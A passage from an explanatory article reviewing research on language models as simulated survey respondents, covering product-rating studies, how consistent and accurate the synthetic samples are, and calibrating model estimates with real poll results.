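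The extra information may also matter less than it seems. *Necessary for What?* (2026), a study of demographic details in synthetic surveys, cites evidence that twins built from hundreds of answers respond much like twins given only demographics.

*Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), a review of the field, describes a study with a more favourable result. Adding survey and interview information raised a model's accuracy on new questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, from 60.4% to 72.8%. People who answered the same questions twice gave the same answer 79.5% of the time, so the added information closed about two thirds of the gap between the model's accuracy and people's own consistency.

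Both results can be true because accuracy and correlation measure different things. If 80% of people agree with a statement, a twin that always agrees will be right 80% of the time but will never identify who disagrees. High accuracy is enough for guessing a typical answer, but a lender or doctor who wants to know how one person differs from others also needs a high correlation. Interviews may also provide more useful information than lists of survey answers, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to establish that.

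### Ranking products, and repeating the same mistake

Companies usually care more about which product to launch than about individuals. The consultancy PyMC Labs and the consumer-goods company Colgate-Palmolive tested models for this purpose in 2025, using 57 surveys in which 9,300 people had rated how likely they were to buy proposed personal-care products. The models wrote their reactions in words, and the researchers converted these into ratings by measuring their similarity to reference statements. This avoids asking the models directly for a number, which tends to produce too narrow a range of answers.

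The study's best-known result is that the synthetic consumers reached 90% of human reliability. This figure is a ratio:

(correlation between the model's and people's product ratings) / (correlation between two groups of people's ratings)

If two groups of people gave the products ratings that had a correlation of 0.80, a model whose ratings had a correlation of 0.72 with people's would score 90%. Dividing by the human correlation is reasonable, because no method should have to predict noise in the human ratings. But correlation ignores the overall level, so a model could rate every product a full point too high without lowering its score. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* that the study also compared answers to hypothetical questions, and nobody measured what customers went on to buy.

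Demographic personas seem to have been useful here, because without them the models became much worse at distinguishing popular products from unpopular ones. The spread of ratings still looked realistic without the personas, so a realistic spread is weak evidence that a synthetic panel can choose a product. Demographic details can also help with one task while making simulated group opinions less accurate in another.

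*Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) summarizes a survey on plant-based meat in which Jahn, Klinke and colleagues found a much poorer match between models and people. They ran the survey in three weekly waves, with human samples and with 21 synthetic datasets from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. Across 123 variables, they measured how consistently each method reproduced its own results from week to week and how well those results matched people's.

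| Method | Consistency between waves |
|---|---|
| One prompt generates a batch of respondents | 0.59 |
| The model adds respondents one after another | 0.75 |
| The model first invents varied personas, then expands them into a larger sample | 0.86 |
| Human samples | 0.87 |

Starting with varied personas made the synthetic samples almost as repeatable as human ones, but their match with people improved much less, averaging below 0.50 in nearly all synthetic conditions. A model that is wrong about meat substitutes can repeat the same error every week, so a company that runs its synthetic survey twice and gets the same answer learns only that the method is stable.

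The two studies are compatible. The Colgate-Palmolive score measures whether a model ranks products in roughly the right order, while Jahn and colleagues compared a wide range of answers, including consumer characteristics and relationships between variables. Their models also had to invent the respondents, so some of the mismatch may come from simulating the wrong mix of people. Giving the models known profiles might have reduced it.

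### What simulated respondents are good for

Defenders of silicon samples can accept most of these results, because few propose to abolish surveys. Argyle and colleagues recommended the method for exploring ideas before paying for human respondents, and a pilot doesn't have to be accurate to catch a confusing question or suggest which of five messages to test properly. Models also have some success predicting whether an experimental treatment will raise or lower an outcome. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* cites work in which models reproduced the direction of many effects but overestimated their size.

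This makes simulated pilots risky for planning the size of an experiment. The number of people needed to detect an effect is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the effect. If a simulation shows twice the true effect, the researcher will recruit only a quarter of the people needed, and may then conclude that the treatment doesn't work.

Group-level patterns provide weaker support for persona prompting. The models in *Pay What LLM Wants* got the direction of many of these patterns right only after receiving real answers from the same people, and Ratto's models failed at the group level, where simulated respondents are supposed to do best.

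Much better evidence supports calibration on human data. Bang and colleagues gave models the real overall result for a poll question and then asked them to estimate the results for individual groups. The table shows how many members of a group a survey would need to match the accuracy of each estimate.

| Source of the group estimates | Without the overall result | With the overall result |
|---|---|---|
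| Claude Fable 5.2 | 27 | 163 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17 | 130 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6 | 36 |
| The overall result itself, used for every group | | 15 |

Even the weakest model now beat the survey average by a wide margin. Most of the improvement comes from arithmetic that a researcher could do by hand:

group estimate = real overall result + (model's group figure − model's overall figure)

In the invented example, the model put graduates at 74% and everyone at 70%, while the true overall figure was 60%. The correction gives 60 + (74 − 70) = 64%, the true figure for graduates. It works because a model that overestimates the overall figure usually overestimates each group's figure too. If the group and overall errors are the same size and have a correlation of ρ, the correction multiplies the model's worth by 1 / [2(1 − ρ)], or 2.5 when ρ is 0.8. It raised Claude Fable 5.2's worth from 27 respondents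 to 116, and putting the overall result in the prompt raised it further to 163.

Claude's estimates add information that the human data alone don't provide. A statistical method that learned from question wording and real survey results, without any language model, was as accurate as a survey of 22 people from the group. When it could also use Claude's estimates, it was as accurate as a survey of 149. The models' estimates evidently contain a good deal of information about how groups differ, and much of their error comes from misestimating overall public opinion.

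Real interviews can also be combined with a simulation directly. If n people answered a question and a model is worth r respondents, the best weighted average is

(n × people's result + r × model's result) / (n + r)

and it is worth n + r respondents. With 50 interviews per question, adding Claude Fable 5.2 gave the equivalent of 81. That is a real saving for a small survey, but a poll of 1,000 people would hardly notice the extra 31.

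These are averages, and a user can't easily tell which questions a model will get wrong. On a broader set of 961 older survey questions, the worst tenth accounted for half of the best model's squared error. Asking a second model helps little, because when the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93% of the time. Accuracy was also lower for populations with less presence online, which are often the hardest to survey and where a simulation would be most useful. For questions that pollsters ask regularly, an earlier poll is a better substitute than any uncalibrated model, since a result from a few weeks before was as informative as 286 respondents.

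Elections test simulations against results that nobody can adjust afterwards. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared synthetic data with same-day polling averages in 14 races. The synthetic data missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for the polling averages. The difference is modest for 14 races, and Verasight again had an interest in the result. But the polling averages were already public, so the simulation would have been useful only if it had beaten them.

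Nearly all of this evidence on calibration concerns opinions. For economic choices, the closest equivalent is the mixture of agents that Horton and colleagues fitted to human play. The mixture improved predictions in new games, but the predictions were still far from accurate.
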